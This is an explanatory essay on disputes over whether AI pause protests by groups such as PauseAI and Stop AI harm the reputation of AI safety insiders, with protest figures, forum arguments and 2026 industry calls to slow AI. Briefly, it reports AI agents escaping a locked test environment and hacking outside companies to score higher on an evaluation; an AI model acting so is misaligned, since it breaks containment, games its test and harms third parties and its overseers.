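# Reputational worries about AI pause activism, and the activists' replies

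## The activists, the insiders and the five worries

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They agree more about the danger than about what to do. Pause activists campaign in public, often by protesting, to halt the development of more powerful AI until someone can show that it is safe. Insiders work on the problem from jobs in AI companies, government, think tanks and funding bodies, where they rely on access and credibility.

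Some insiders fear that street protest, arrests and alarming language make the whole cause look fringe. They ask activists for restraint and occasionally deny in public any connection with them. Activists tend to reply that quiet persuasion has not slowed the companies down, and that restraint has its own drawbacks. The two sides disagree about tactics. A person can want a pause but think it unwise to march for one, and an insider who thinks a pause is unworkable may still be glad that others are protesting.

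### The groups and their rules

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had published that March. The institute is now PauseAI's largest funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and has since grown into a network of local chapters. It wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, secured by an international treaty. It forbids its members to use violence or break the law.

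PauseAI's supporters dislike the label "anti-AI". When the newsletter Transformer published a guide to the protest groups in November 2025, one reader replied by quoting PauseAI's FAQ, which describes many members as techno-optimists. Laiba Rehman, a volunteer whom the magazine Huck profiled in October 2026, fits that description. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that she took up biology alongside an astrophysics degree in the hope of extending human life, then put the degree on hold because she came to believe that AI could kill everyone first.

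PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild-animal welfare at a think tank. It shares PauseAI's demand and its ban on illegal action. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets volunteers and keeps tight control of its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views. So activists practise message discipline too, meaning they try to keep everyone who speaks for the cause to a small set of agreed claims.

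Stop AI broke away from PauseAI over this rule. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had taken part in PauseAI but wanted to break the law in protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore said. In 2024 they started their own group, which grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do, and Stop AI wants nobody to build it. The group practices civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and nonviolently and accepting arrest. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. OpenAI also locked down its San Francisco offices in 2025 over threats that Kirchner had allegedly made. Stop AI says that it removed both founders that year and that its current leaders are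 committed to nonviolence.

Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco campaign that began in 2026, is the newest of the four. It uses marches and rallies to demand that the head of each leading AI company publicly promise to pause if the others do.

Other groups join the same marches but make different demands. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in the United States in August 2026. It wants federal legislation.

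### How many people turn up

The protests are small by the standards of other causes, and most of them are recent.

| Date | Protest | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind, London | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | a few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others, London | about 300 |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | about 200 |
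| July 2026 | San Francisco | about 400 |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout, outside OpenAI, San Francisco | about two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK, London | about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and over 30 other organisations, London | hundreds |

The February figure is reliable. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated the crowd at 300 at its peak, and the organisers' press release (PauseAI, 2026) gave an only slightly higher number. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including a discussion meeting after the march.

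The November figure is less certain. The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reports nearly a thousand marchers in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, as does Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, on a trade news site. But *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports only "hundreds" at the same march. A thousand is probably the upper end.

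Growth has also been uneven. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported two dozen people outside OpenAI in October, far fewer than the July crowd in the same city, though the October protest was a Tuesday walkout with rallies in some 50 cities. And turnout does not always measure support for a pause. According to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026), the December march brought together groups including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK and Extinction Rebellion to ask for tighter regulation, with complaints about copyright, lost jobs, disinformation and environmental damage.

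Far more people sign up than march. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of supporters within days in September 2026. The surge was set off by news of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic. An insider's resignation did more for recruitment that month than three years of demonstrations, although the demonstrators had built the organisation that people joined.

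The small numbers matter to the dispute about reputation because a strange placard that would go unnoticed in a crowd of a hundred thousand may well be in the photograph the press publishes of a crowd of two hundred.

### Who the insiders are and what they depend on

Insiders include safety researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, officials who draft AI rules, policy analysts who brief legislators, and the funders who pay for much of this work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose guide to the protest groups is therefore not entirely independent. Many insiders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into AI safety.

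Few of these people can make anyone follow their advice. A researcher at a company can recommend a delay, but managers can overrule it. An analyst can warn a legislator's aide that a new model might help somebody build a weapon, but the aide can't test the claim and has to judge whether the analyst is a serious person. If the aide decides not, nobody will read the evidence behind the warning. Access is also easy to withdraw, since a company can stop inviting outside advisers and a legislative office can stop returning calls without explaining why.

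The resulting caution can look excessive to people who do not share it. The Center for AI Safety was behind a well-known 2023 statement on AI risk that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed. In 2025 it hired the podcast host John Sherman to lead its public engagement, but parted ways with him soon afterwards, when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the risk.

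### Inside game and outside game

People who work on political change often distinguish an inside game from an outside game. The inside game tries to persuade decision-makers through access, expertise and negotiation, such as by briefing them privately, drafting an amendment or getting a company to agree to run a safety test. The outside game uses public pressure to change which decisions are risky for them. A minister who is unmoved by an argument about AI may still respond to a large number of letters from the public.

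Activists have given a specific reason for protesting rather than working as insiders. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a call to demonstrate from October 2023, cited polls in which over 70% of people wanted to slow AI down and over 60% wanted regulation that would actively prevent superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. No draft law anywhere would have prevented it. The call attributed this to lobbying, saying that politicians were mostly meeting the heads of AI companies. If that is right, sending a few more polite safety experts to meet politicians will not change much, because the companies will always have more people lobbying. But if politicians hesitate because they find the risk implausible, the experts' credibility matters a lot.

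The two games do not correspond exactly to the two camps, and activists have some political access of their own to lose. ControlAI, a British campaign group that once flew a blimp over an international AI summit, holds no demonstrations and has persuaded members of both Houses of Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. That is inside game, yet the group's published plan includes over 500 words attacking Open Philanthropy. PauseAI UK hosted Brando Benifei, a main architect of the European Union's AI Act, at a weekend event, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several people who attended later met their own members of the European Parliament. Elmore's group combined its April 2026 demonstration on Capitol Hill with meetings in Congress.

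### Reputation as common property

Insiders have a reason to care what activists do only if outsiders judge the two groups together, and outsiders often do. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and two people who left one founded the other, so a casual reader could easily take them for one organisation. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people easily conflate the groups that raise concerns about AI. Elmore expects this confusion to fade as the subject becomes familiar, and says people will find it harder to paint all the groups "with one brush".

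Until then, a good reputation in AI safety is somewhat like a shared pasture. Suppose a blockade brings its organisers publicity worth 3 units to them but reduces trust in the field by 10 units, spread evenly over ten organisations, including theirs. The organisers gain 3 and lose 1, so they go ahead, and the field as a whole is 7 units worse off. They don't have to be foolish or malicious to use up trust that others rely on.

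The same arithmetic also applies to protests that help, though people who ask for restraint mention this less often. Suppose a march takes 3 units of effort to organise and produces 10 units of benefit by raising public concern, again spread over ten organisations. The organisers' share is only 1 unit, so they stay at home. On this model the field gets too many protests that do harm and too few that help, and the model gives no way to tell which kind a given protest is.

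Insiders can also affect the movement's shared reputation. When they take a salary from an AI company, the public may come to think that AI safety is a branch of the industry, which hurts the people who want the industry to stop. Stop AI has acted on roughly this view. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and accused the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, of being a murderer.

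### Five different worries

People often complain in general terms that pause activism is bad for the cause. This complaint combines at least five worries, which need to be considered separately because addressing one may not address the others (better placards won't correct a false prediction) and because each requires different kinds of evidence.

The worry about looking fringe is a worry about guilt by association, in which audiences judge one group by the conduct or image of another that shares its cause. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on the partisan blog Legal Insurrection about a September march past OpenAI and Anthropic, is the kind of coverage that insiders dread. It puts the word "protests" in quotation marks and dwells on the marchers' apocalyptic predictions. The post is an example of how a hostile writer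 can portray a march, but it is weak evidence of whether undecided readers think worse of AI safety afterwards. Measuring that requires surveys taken before and after protests, or experiments that show a protest to some people and not to others and then ask both groups about the cause and its moderate organisations.

The worry about losing access involves far fewer people, only the executives, legislators and aides who decide whom to meet. Polls of the public can't show whether access has been lost, because a committee chair may avoid a group that voters like or meet one they have never heard of. The useful evidence is cancelled meetings, withdrawn invitations and testimony from the gatekeepers. It is hard to collect because there is no record of a meeting that was never offered.

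Overstating true claims can also discredit them. Rehman, the volunteer in Huck's profile, believes that AI could bring about extinction within two years. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Foot that without a pause a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade was "somewhat optimistic". If those dates pass without catastrophe, listeners may dismiss more careful warnings as well. Weak arguments on neighbouring subjects can do similar damage. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone, but it expresses mixed feelings about the February march and dismisses a common complaint about AI, its water use, as simply dumb. Books and think-tank reports can also overstate their case, so the problem is not specific to protest. Testing the worry would mean comparing activists' claims with what the evidence supported at the time, and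 finding out whether missed predictions lower trust.

Another objection is that one actor decides for everybody. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the action happens too often, because the person who most overrates it decides. If nine groups judge a blockade harmful and a tenth judges it helpful, the blockade goes ahead. Stop AI's origin fits this pattern, since PauseAI's leaders refused to allow illegal action but could not bind anyone who was willing to leave. Favourable press afterwards does not answer the objection, which is about how people reach a decision, because a reckless decision can still turn out well. What matters is whether the act can do lasting harm to others, whether the people who held back had independent reasons for doing so, and whether anyone asked them.

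The worry about encouraging violence is the most serious of the five, and it is only partly about reputation. If talk of imminent extinction led someone to attack a person, that would be terrible even if no newspaper connected the two. The worry became urgent after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Evidence of whether activism encourages violence would come from attackers' accounts of their motives, records of their contact with activist groups, and how those groups responded when someone raised the subject of violence.

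## Looking fringe: guilt by association and the case against a popular movement

People who fear guilt by association rarely spell out their argument in full. It needs four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot tell AI safety groups apart.
2. They dislike or distrust activists.
3. Their dislike spreads from the activists to everybody else who works on AI safety.
4. The field loses more from this than it gains from the attention that protests attract.

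The conclusion, that activists should stop or at least change their methods, follows only if all four premises hold. Suppose half the people who see a protest confuse its organisers with the rest of the field, half of those people dislike protesters, and half of those who dislike them think worse of AI safety researchers as a result. Then the protest has made one viewer in eight think worse of the researchers. Whether that is too many depends on how many of the other viewers now take the risk more seriously, and on whether those who think worse of the researchers include people with influence over policy, such as the chair of a Senate committee.

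### Telling the groups apart

Both outsiders and people much closer to the dispute confuse the groups. In an online exchange with Elmore, an effective altruist criticised PauseAI for the protest in which someone had called a conference speaker a murderer. The critic then learned from a friend that the protester came from Stop AI, and apologised. Elmore complained that Stop AI had hurt her group by "basically stealing our name". A legislator's aide who follows these organisations less closely could certainly make the same mistake.

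News pictures encourage the same confusion. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, NPR's report, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026), ran with a photograph of July's Stop the AI Race march. The marchers had walked from one company's office to the other's to demand that those same executives commit to a pause. A reader who only glanced at the page would have thought they were all on the same side. That probably helped the marchers, and it is hard to see how it harmed the executives. People who warn about guilt by association tend to forget that association can also make a movement look more respectable.

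Many observers overlook the activists. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the slowdown campaign of earlier years to AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, and did not mention PauseAI or Stop AI. If reporters leave these groups out of the cause's history, the groups can't have done much to harm its reputation, at least among those reporters' readers.

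### Whether people dislike activists

In December 2024, a writer on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for well over a decade, criticized PauseAI for how it looked. The writer thought AI had a good chance of ending humanity, shared PauseAI's goal, and had met some of its members and found them good and thoughtful, but still wanted the group to change nearly everything it did. The objections were to its slogans in capital letters, the pause symbols beside people's names online and its protests outside company headquarters. The writer argued that the public increasingly regards activists as "defect-bots", a game theory term for players who betray everyone they deal with, because some activists attack works of art, block roads and lie about their opponents. The writer said outright that PauseAI does none of this, but argued that by adopting the style of people who do,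 it leads the public to class AI safety with them and will soon repel more people than it draws.

The charge is against protest itself, so PauseAI could not escape it by vetting every volunteer and checking every leaflet, and neither could any other group that marches. The writer gave no survey and no example of a person whom PauseAI had put off, and one commenter replied that the claim about activists was "huge if true". The writer's own experience suggests that the suspicion fades when people meet members, though most people never will. Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, which makes the post's prediction look weaker. The post could still be right, because nobody has counted the people repelled.

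A month before that post, the forum user Eevee (2024) had asked *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Marcus Abramovitch answered that PauseAI performed "juvenile stunts" that made effective altruists and AI safety advocates look like idiots. Screaming that people are evil would not build the relationships needed to get anything done, Abramovitch wrote, and useful work meant drafting bills, lobbying for safety standards and training researchers.

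Yanni Kyriacos asked for evidence. Abramovitch searched YouTube for a PauseAI protest and linked to the first result, in which protesters chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are reckless. Søren Elverlin pointed out that nobody from PauseAI calls anyone evil in the video. Abramovitch agreed and admitted he might have misremembered, but said he was still "directionally correct". Ben West then said that "reckless" was pretty tame for a chant, and compared it to a sign at another protest that accused a university of funding genocide. West suspected that the real disagreement was about policy, since Abramovitch did not seem to want PauseAI to succeed. Abramovitch replied that he was unsure whether a pause was a good idea, and that chants like these look ridiculous to onlookers who know little about the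 subject.

The evidence for juvenile stunts was one video and a guess about how strangers would react to it. Abramovitch can fairly object that "sucks" is juvenile, but "reckless" is a factual charge that a listener can weigh. That charge has since become more respectable. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) used the same word about building AI too fast. West's suspicion is also relevant, because someone who thinks a pause is a bad policy will find a march for it embarrassing however the marchers behave, and may sincerely report this as a worry about reputation.

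Matrice Jacobine made a better argument in the same thread. Jacobine wrote that PauseAI copies the climate movement, but that climate activists have a scientific consensus behind them and AI safety does not. Jacobine argued that passers-by who see people blockading an AI company over human extinction will therefore take them for caricature doomsayers, as people in the mid-nineteenth century would have taken Extinction Rebellion. Greg Colbourn thought a fairer comparison was the late 1980s, when the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate. Elmore asked how people thought consensus came about, arguing that it comes partly from people acting as though an issue matters and contesting what the industry says about it.

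Kyriacos objected that the public already favoured slowing AI down. Another user replied that wanting to slow AI down is different from wanting to slow it down because it might kill everyone. That is correct, and activists often ignore it when they cite polls. Jacobine, however, was judging the public mood mainly from comments on social media. The useful part of the argument is that sounding alarmed harms a person's reputation less when more experts sound alarmed too. Experts' opinions have moved a long way since 2024, so the harm is presumably smaller now.

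A short quarrel in the thread also shows why these arguments rarely end. One critic compared AI policy to a professional football match in which the professionals know the rules and are scoring goals, and then an amateur wanders onto the pitch and has to be guarded against. A supporter of PauseAI answered that none of the professionals was even trying to score. The critic called this completely false and apologised for not being able to say more. The supporter replied that this secrecy was part of the problem. Insiders often can't disclose their successes without endangering them, so activists are being asked to stay at home because of successes they have to take on trust.

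### Small protests

Elmore argued at greater length on LessWrong about whether a small protest is worse than none. She held that small protests are the only way to get to big ones and that the fear of backlash is baseless. Her main opponent thought that ordinary people are instinctively wary of a group that has gathered in the street to oppose something, especially when the cause is unfamiliar, and that a distant crowd, unlike a flyer with an argument or a link, mostly communicates that some people are angry. The opponent suggested that an AI company could exploit this by paying for an article that linked the protesters to the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with letter bombs in a campaign against modern technology. The opponent did not claim to know that protests did net harm, and asked whether Elmore had looked at the research or polled any bystanders.

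Elmore replied that no good dataset exists, that historical cases have too many uncontrolled variables, and that she was confident in her understanding of social change. She also accused her opponent of projecting, saying that hardly anyone outside this online community would associate PauseAI with the Unabomber. Neither of them had evidence about bystanders. A PauseAI volunteer came closest to providing some, by describing how people respond to flyers in a busy public place. The volunteer said that most of the initial hostility comes from passers-by who think the flyer is in favour of AI. The volunteer also said that between a quarter and a half of people are open to the idea of extinction risk, while the rest do not argue but care more about jobs, deepfakes or weapons. This is one enthusiast's impression, and people who stop for a flyer are not a random sample, but Elmore's opponent welcomed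 it as the sort of information that had been missing.

Another participant, who had helped with protests over internet freedom and a railway station in Germany, disputed the claim about growth. Those protests were large almost from the start because the news had already made people angry. They thought a movement that stays small for many months will probably never grow, and may even make people who dismissed a weak version of its message a little more likely to dismiss the next one. Elmore's San Francisco protests were consistently drawing 25 to 40 people at the time. Someone else suggested that organisers are useful mainly because they are ready when an incident occurs. Germany had a strong environmental movement when the Fukushima nuclear plant failed in 2011, and mass protests followed there, while countries without such a movement saw almost none.

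The marches of 2026 fit this last suggestion best. London's crowds stayed small until 2026 and then grew, probably peaking in November after a summer of alarming news about AI. Years of small turnouts did not prevent that growth, so any inoculation was weak, but they did not produce it on their own either. In San Francisco, about 400 people turned out in July 2026 for Stop the AI Race, a campaign only months old. This gives little support to the idea that one group must patiently build from 30 people to 300.

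### Leicht's case against a popular movement

The arguments so far concern how existing protesters look. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht opposed the whole project of organising the public around AI safety. PauseAI had just made national headlines in Britain with a campaign against Google DeepMind, and funders were taking an interest. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was due out two weeks later. Its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and are among the best-known writers on extinction risk. Leicht expected a popular movement to hurt AI safety, whether advocates hoped to win through public support or through experts.

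His first reason is that a movement needs a fixed demand, but good AI policy keeps changing. People join for a vague idea and a specific request, and they judge success by whether the request is met. If leaders change it, members feel betrayed and the movement splits. Yet the right request depends on technical facts that change every year, such as how close Chinese models are and how companies divide computing power between training models and running them. By 2025, a movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or on a legal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training would have been asking for something unworkable.

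Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths and see whether each policy works. Leicht thought AI safety had no such measure. A fall in the chance of extinction can't be observed, and some apparent victories do harm, as when a company stops releasing its strongest models to the public but keeps using them internally. He added that legislators who face a vague public demand for "AI regulation" can satisfy it with a law that does nothing about the serious risks.

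This point is strong against some demands but weak against others, such as the mutual promise that Stop the AI Race wants from company heads, which has no threshold to go out of date. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, said that he would not have joined a march against AI in general and came because he admired the elegance of this demand. Leicht's comparison with Brexit is also weaker than he suggests. He used Britain's Leave campaign as an example of a movement that won with one fixed aim and could not transfer its energy to another. A reader replied that much the same coalition later reassembled under the same leader, with larger demands and a story about elites who had thwarted the original ones. The reader added that this hardly improves the quality of policy, so most of Leicht's worry stands even though the example fails.

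AI safety now also has visible events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Such incidents can be counted. The count is a poor measure of extinction risk, but road safety campaigners have managed with road deaths, which are also a poor measure of some dangers on the road.

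Leicht's second reason is that people with other priorities would capture a popular movement. Few people who want AI regulated are thinking about extinction. To grow, a movement has to draw on fear for jobs, environmental concern, dislike of technology companies and anger about inequality, which are easier to campaign on than loss of control. Once people with these concerns are the majority, they will decide the movement's goals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI evaluations, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the situation, citing the quarrel over data centres' water use. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US thought the danger was manageable. His group accepts people with any worry about AI if they support its proposed solutions, and it works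 to keep its message bipartisan.

Both can cite events in London in late 2026. The December march combined several causes, largely as Leicht predicted. But PauseAI UK had held its own march for a pause two weeks earlier and kept its demand intact. Coalitions seem easier to capture than an organisation that requires people to agree with one policy before they join.

### Astroturf and the 99 senators

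Leicht's third and most original reason is that popular support for AI regulation already exists, and organising it would make it look fake. His example is a moratorium that would have stopped American states from making their own AI laws. The industry wanted it, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025. Leicht credited a populist revolt on the right, led by the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Senators believed that the anger was genuine, and supporters of the moratorium had no answer to it. If AI safety funders had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, those supporters could have traced the phone calls senators received back to the funders and told senators to ignore the calls.

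This argument rests on a claim that politicians discount public pressure when they can see that a campaign organized it. Suppose that 5,000 people call a senator's office. If they called unprompted, and only one in a hundred concerned voters ever calls, the senator can infer that about 500,000 voters are concerned. If a campaign recruited every caller, the total may be barely more than 5,000. The senator cares about that total, so evidence of recruitment makes the same calls much less persuasive. Leicht reported that officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money went and dismissing advice that they could link to its major funders.

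The example does not fully support the argument. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium. Leicht acknowledged this in a footnote, but said its contribution was too small beside Bannon's to discredit the result. So a little organised activism did no damage in the one real case, and it remains a conjecture that a lot of it would. Bannon's push was hardly spontaneous either, since he told a large broadcast audience what to be angry about and whom to ring. Senators evidently did not mind that someone had organised the callers, provided that the callers were sincere. Senators can also use opinion polls to see how many voters care, without relying on who calls them.

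Astroturfing means passing off organised and funded support as spontaneous. An openly funded group whose real members say what they think is engaged in politics, not astroturfing. Leicht would reply that opponents won't respect the distinction, and some evidence supports him. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published that October in the conservative student paper the Stanford Review, alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already dismissed communication about AI risk as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

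But Wang's targets include philanthropic organisations, research non-profits, political action committees, politicians and industry leaders, as well as advocacy groups. Most of these are insiders who work without public protest. They faced the same accusation as the groups that organise the public, and would have faced it even if nobody had ever marched. Both activists and insiders can protect themselves from the charge by being open about their money.

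### Experts and the company they keep

Leicht's last reason is the association argument, with a better account of how it works. Few people know the history of AI safety or the people in it. A visible movement would be the first thing most people learned about the subject, so it would determine how they saw everyone in the field. AI safety also has enemies who will use whatever they can against it. Movements need uncomfortable allies and simple slogans, and opponents can blame the think tanks for each lapse, especially when the same funders pay for both. Leicht knew of research suggesting that confrontational groups can help moderate ones, but he noted that the benefit depends on the public seeing the two as clearly distinct. He thought this very unlikely for a movement that AI safety funders had themselves set up.

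He cited the damage that Sam Bankman-Fried did to AI safety as proof that one person's conduct can hurt the reputation of others in the field. Bankman-Fried was a cryptocurrency billionaire and a leading donor to effective altruism, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The case supports the claim that outsiders judge the field by its most notorious member. But it fits poorly with an argument for protecting insiders from activists, because Bankman-Fried was himself a prominent insider.

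Leicht recommended narrow organisations that speak for one constituency on one issue, instead of a movement. His model was Encode, a youth advocacy group that had made progress by campaigning for laws on child sexual abuse material. Others might organise workers around labour questions or artists around copyright. He thought such groups were harder to capture, and that if one embarrassed itself, the damage would be limited to that group because nobody would identify it as an AI safety group. He advised funders to dissociate themselves very clearly from movement-building, and policy organisations not to try to use any surge of public interest that a book or protest might create.

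This is hard to reconcile with his worry about astroturf. If an artists' group cares about copyright, its support for AI safety policy is incidental and may end when the copyright dispute does. If AI safety funders created the group to provide that support while hiding their role, it fits the definition of astroturfing much better than PauseAI does, because PauseAI has its purpose in its name. Leicht is right to ask for groups that can credibly claim to represent their constituency's own convictions, but that condition also limits how much the rest of the field can expect from them.

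### The organisers' reply

John Sherman, the podcast host whom the Center for AI Safety hired and soon let go, responded beneath the essay. He asked how Leicht dared to suggest that the fate of Sherman's children was a matter for a small group in San Francisco, and whether Leicht knew of any successful mass movement without the masses. Leicht replied that anyone was welcome to engage, and that he objected only to people building popular engagement strategically. He argued that if the public cared as much as Sherman said, nobody needed to build a movement. But Elmore had pointed out in her own dispute that large demonstrations nearly always rest on earlier organising, even when they look spontaneous. Even a widely shared opinion can have no effect on a bill if the people who hold it don't know when the committee meets.

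Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the campaign group Humans First, made this case more calmly in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a Transformer article from spring 2026. He said that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the law. He called Leicht's outlook typical of the "anti-politics" of AI safety. On the industry's side, Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that backs AI-friendly candidates, had reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy argued that a cause will never match that sort of power through persuasion alone and needs allies who have some power of their own.

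McCoy does not deny that a movement would bring embarrassments, but he thinks its absence would do more harm. He has the stronger argument here. If Congress had been likely to leave AI alone, Leicht's caution would have done little harm, because insiders could have kept their credibility until it was needed. But if a law is coming anyway, their credibility is wasted unless they use it while the law is being written.

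He is less convincing on what the allies would ask for. Sherman told Transformer that campaigners should seek out people who are worried about their children or about data centres, and that AI safety needs "side roads" to reach its destination. In a 2025 poll by the research organisation Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Sherman and McCoy see this as a reason to join a coalition, but Leicht would expect the coalition to drop existential risk once bargaining starts. McCoy also said that a message about extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but marches in San Francisco and London showed within months that he was wrong. Activists may need to dilute their message less than their own defenders thought.

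The same article questions how much reputation insiders had left to protect. A former Biden official had told Politico that the left in Washington regards effective altruists as "the devil", while Silicon Valley places them near Elizabeth Warren. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts from about 2024, one of the most common complaints was that the field was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, observed that outsiders find it hard to trust people whose stated motives lead to the same results as seeking power. Protesters did not cause these problems. Leicht conceded that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution.

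### "Fringe" after the calls to slow down

"Fringe" can describe an opinion that few experts hold, people with no standing, or a style of expression. In 2023, critics of the pause movement could mean all three at once, but they no longer can.

The change had begun by October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 50,000 people signed. The Center for AI Safety said the signatories included five Nobel laureates, the world's two most cited scientists, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. The call is narrower than PauseAI's demand to stop training the most powerful general systems, since it covers only superintelligence, but both would hold back development until it can be done safely.

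The companies' own staff then spoke up in "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter published on 28 July 2026 that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. By one count, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, a small minority that included a large share of the best-known staff.

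In early September the legislators behind three of the strongest state AI safety laws in the United States published their own appeal. In the statement, hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they call on the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing and describe such coordination as probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

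Activists can fairly claim that much of their diagnosis is now the official view of the people they were protesting against. PauseAI had been saying since 2023 that the companies are racing, that safety work may not keep up, and that no company will stop alone. Stop the AI Race's demand for a conditional promise predates the letter and addresses the competitive pressure the letter describes.

The activists' remedy has not been adopted. The letter calls for the means to slow down later, but The Decoder noted that it does not call for a stop or a pause. Amodei wrote that pausing in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too primitive to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, just as bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the OpenAI agents' hacking spree. In November, *We Must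 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He instead proposed legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He thinks the activists were wrong in 2023 and are still wrong about the remedy. They would answer that the obvious use of those three years was to prepare.

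Insiders can claim that their side produced the letter and that their methods made it work. Zvi thought it succeeded partly because its drafters avoided the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" and asked only for preparation, so people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. One OpenAI employee who signed stressed that they opposed a stop, and called this the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. This is the best evidence that the activists' vocabulary loses them support, since some of the people who mattered most would apparently not have signed under their slogan. Soares thought the careful wording did more harm. He called the letter "softpedaling", and said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once and nobody would open a statement by promising better commutes.

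Before that summer, insiders' years of access had not led the heads of the leading companies to call publicly for a slowdown. Axios attributed the shift to a run of disclosures by the companies about what their models had done, and Amodei gave similar reasons. Neither mentioned protests or patient advice from safety researchers. Respectable messengers can also lose credibility, including over commercial interests that volunteer protesters don't have. The commentator Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the admission that a commercial race is dangerous, but asked why anyone should let Amodei set the pace when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

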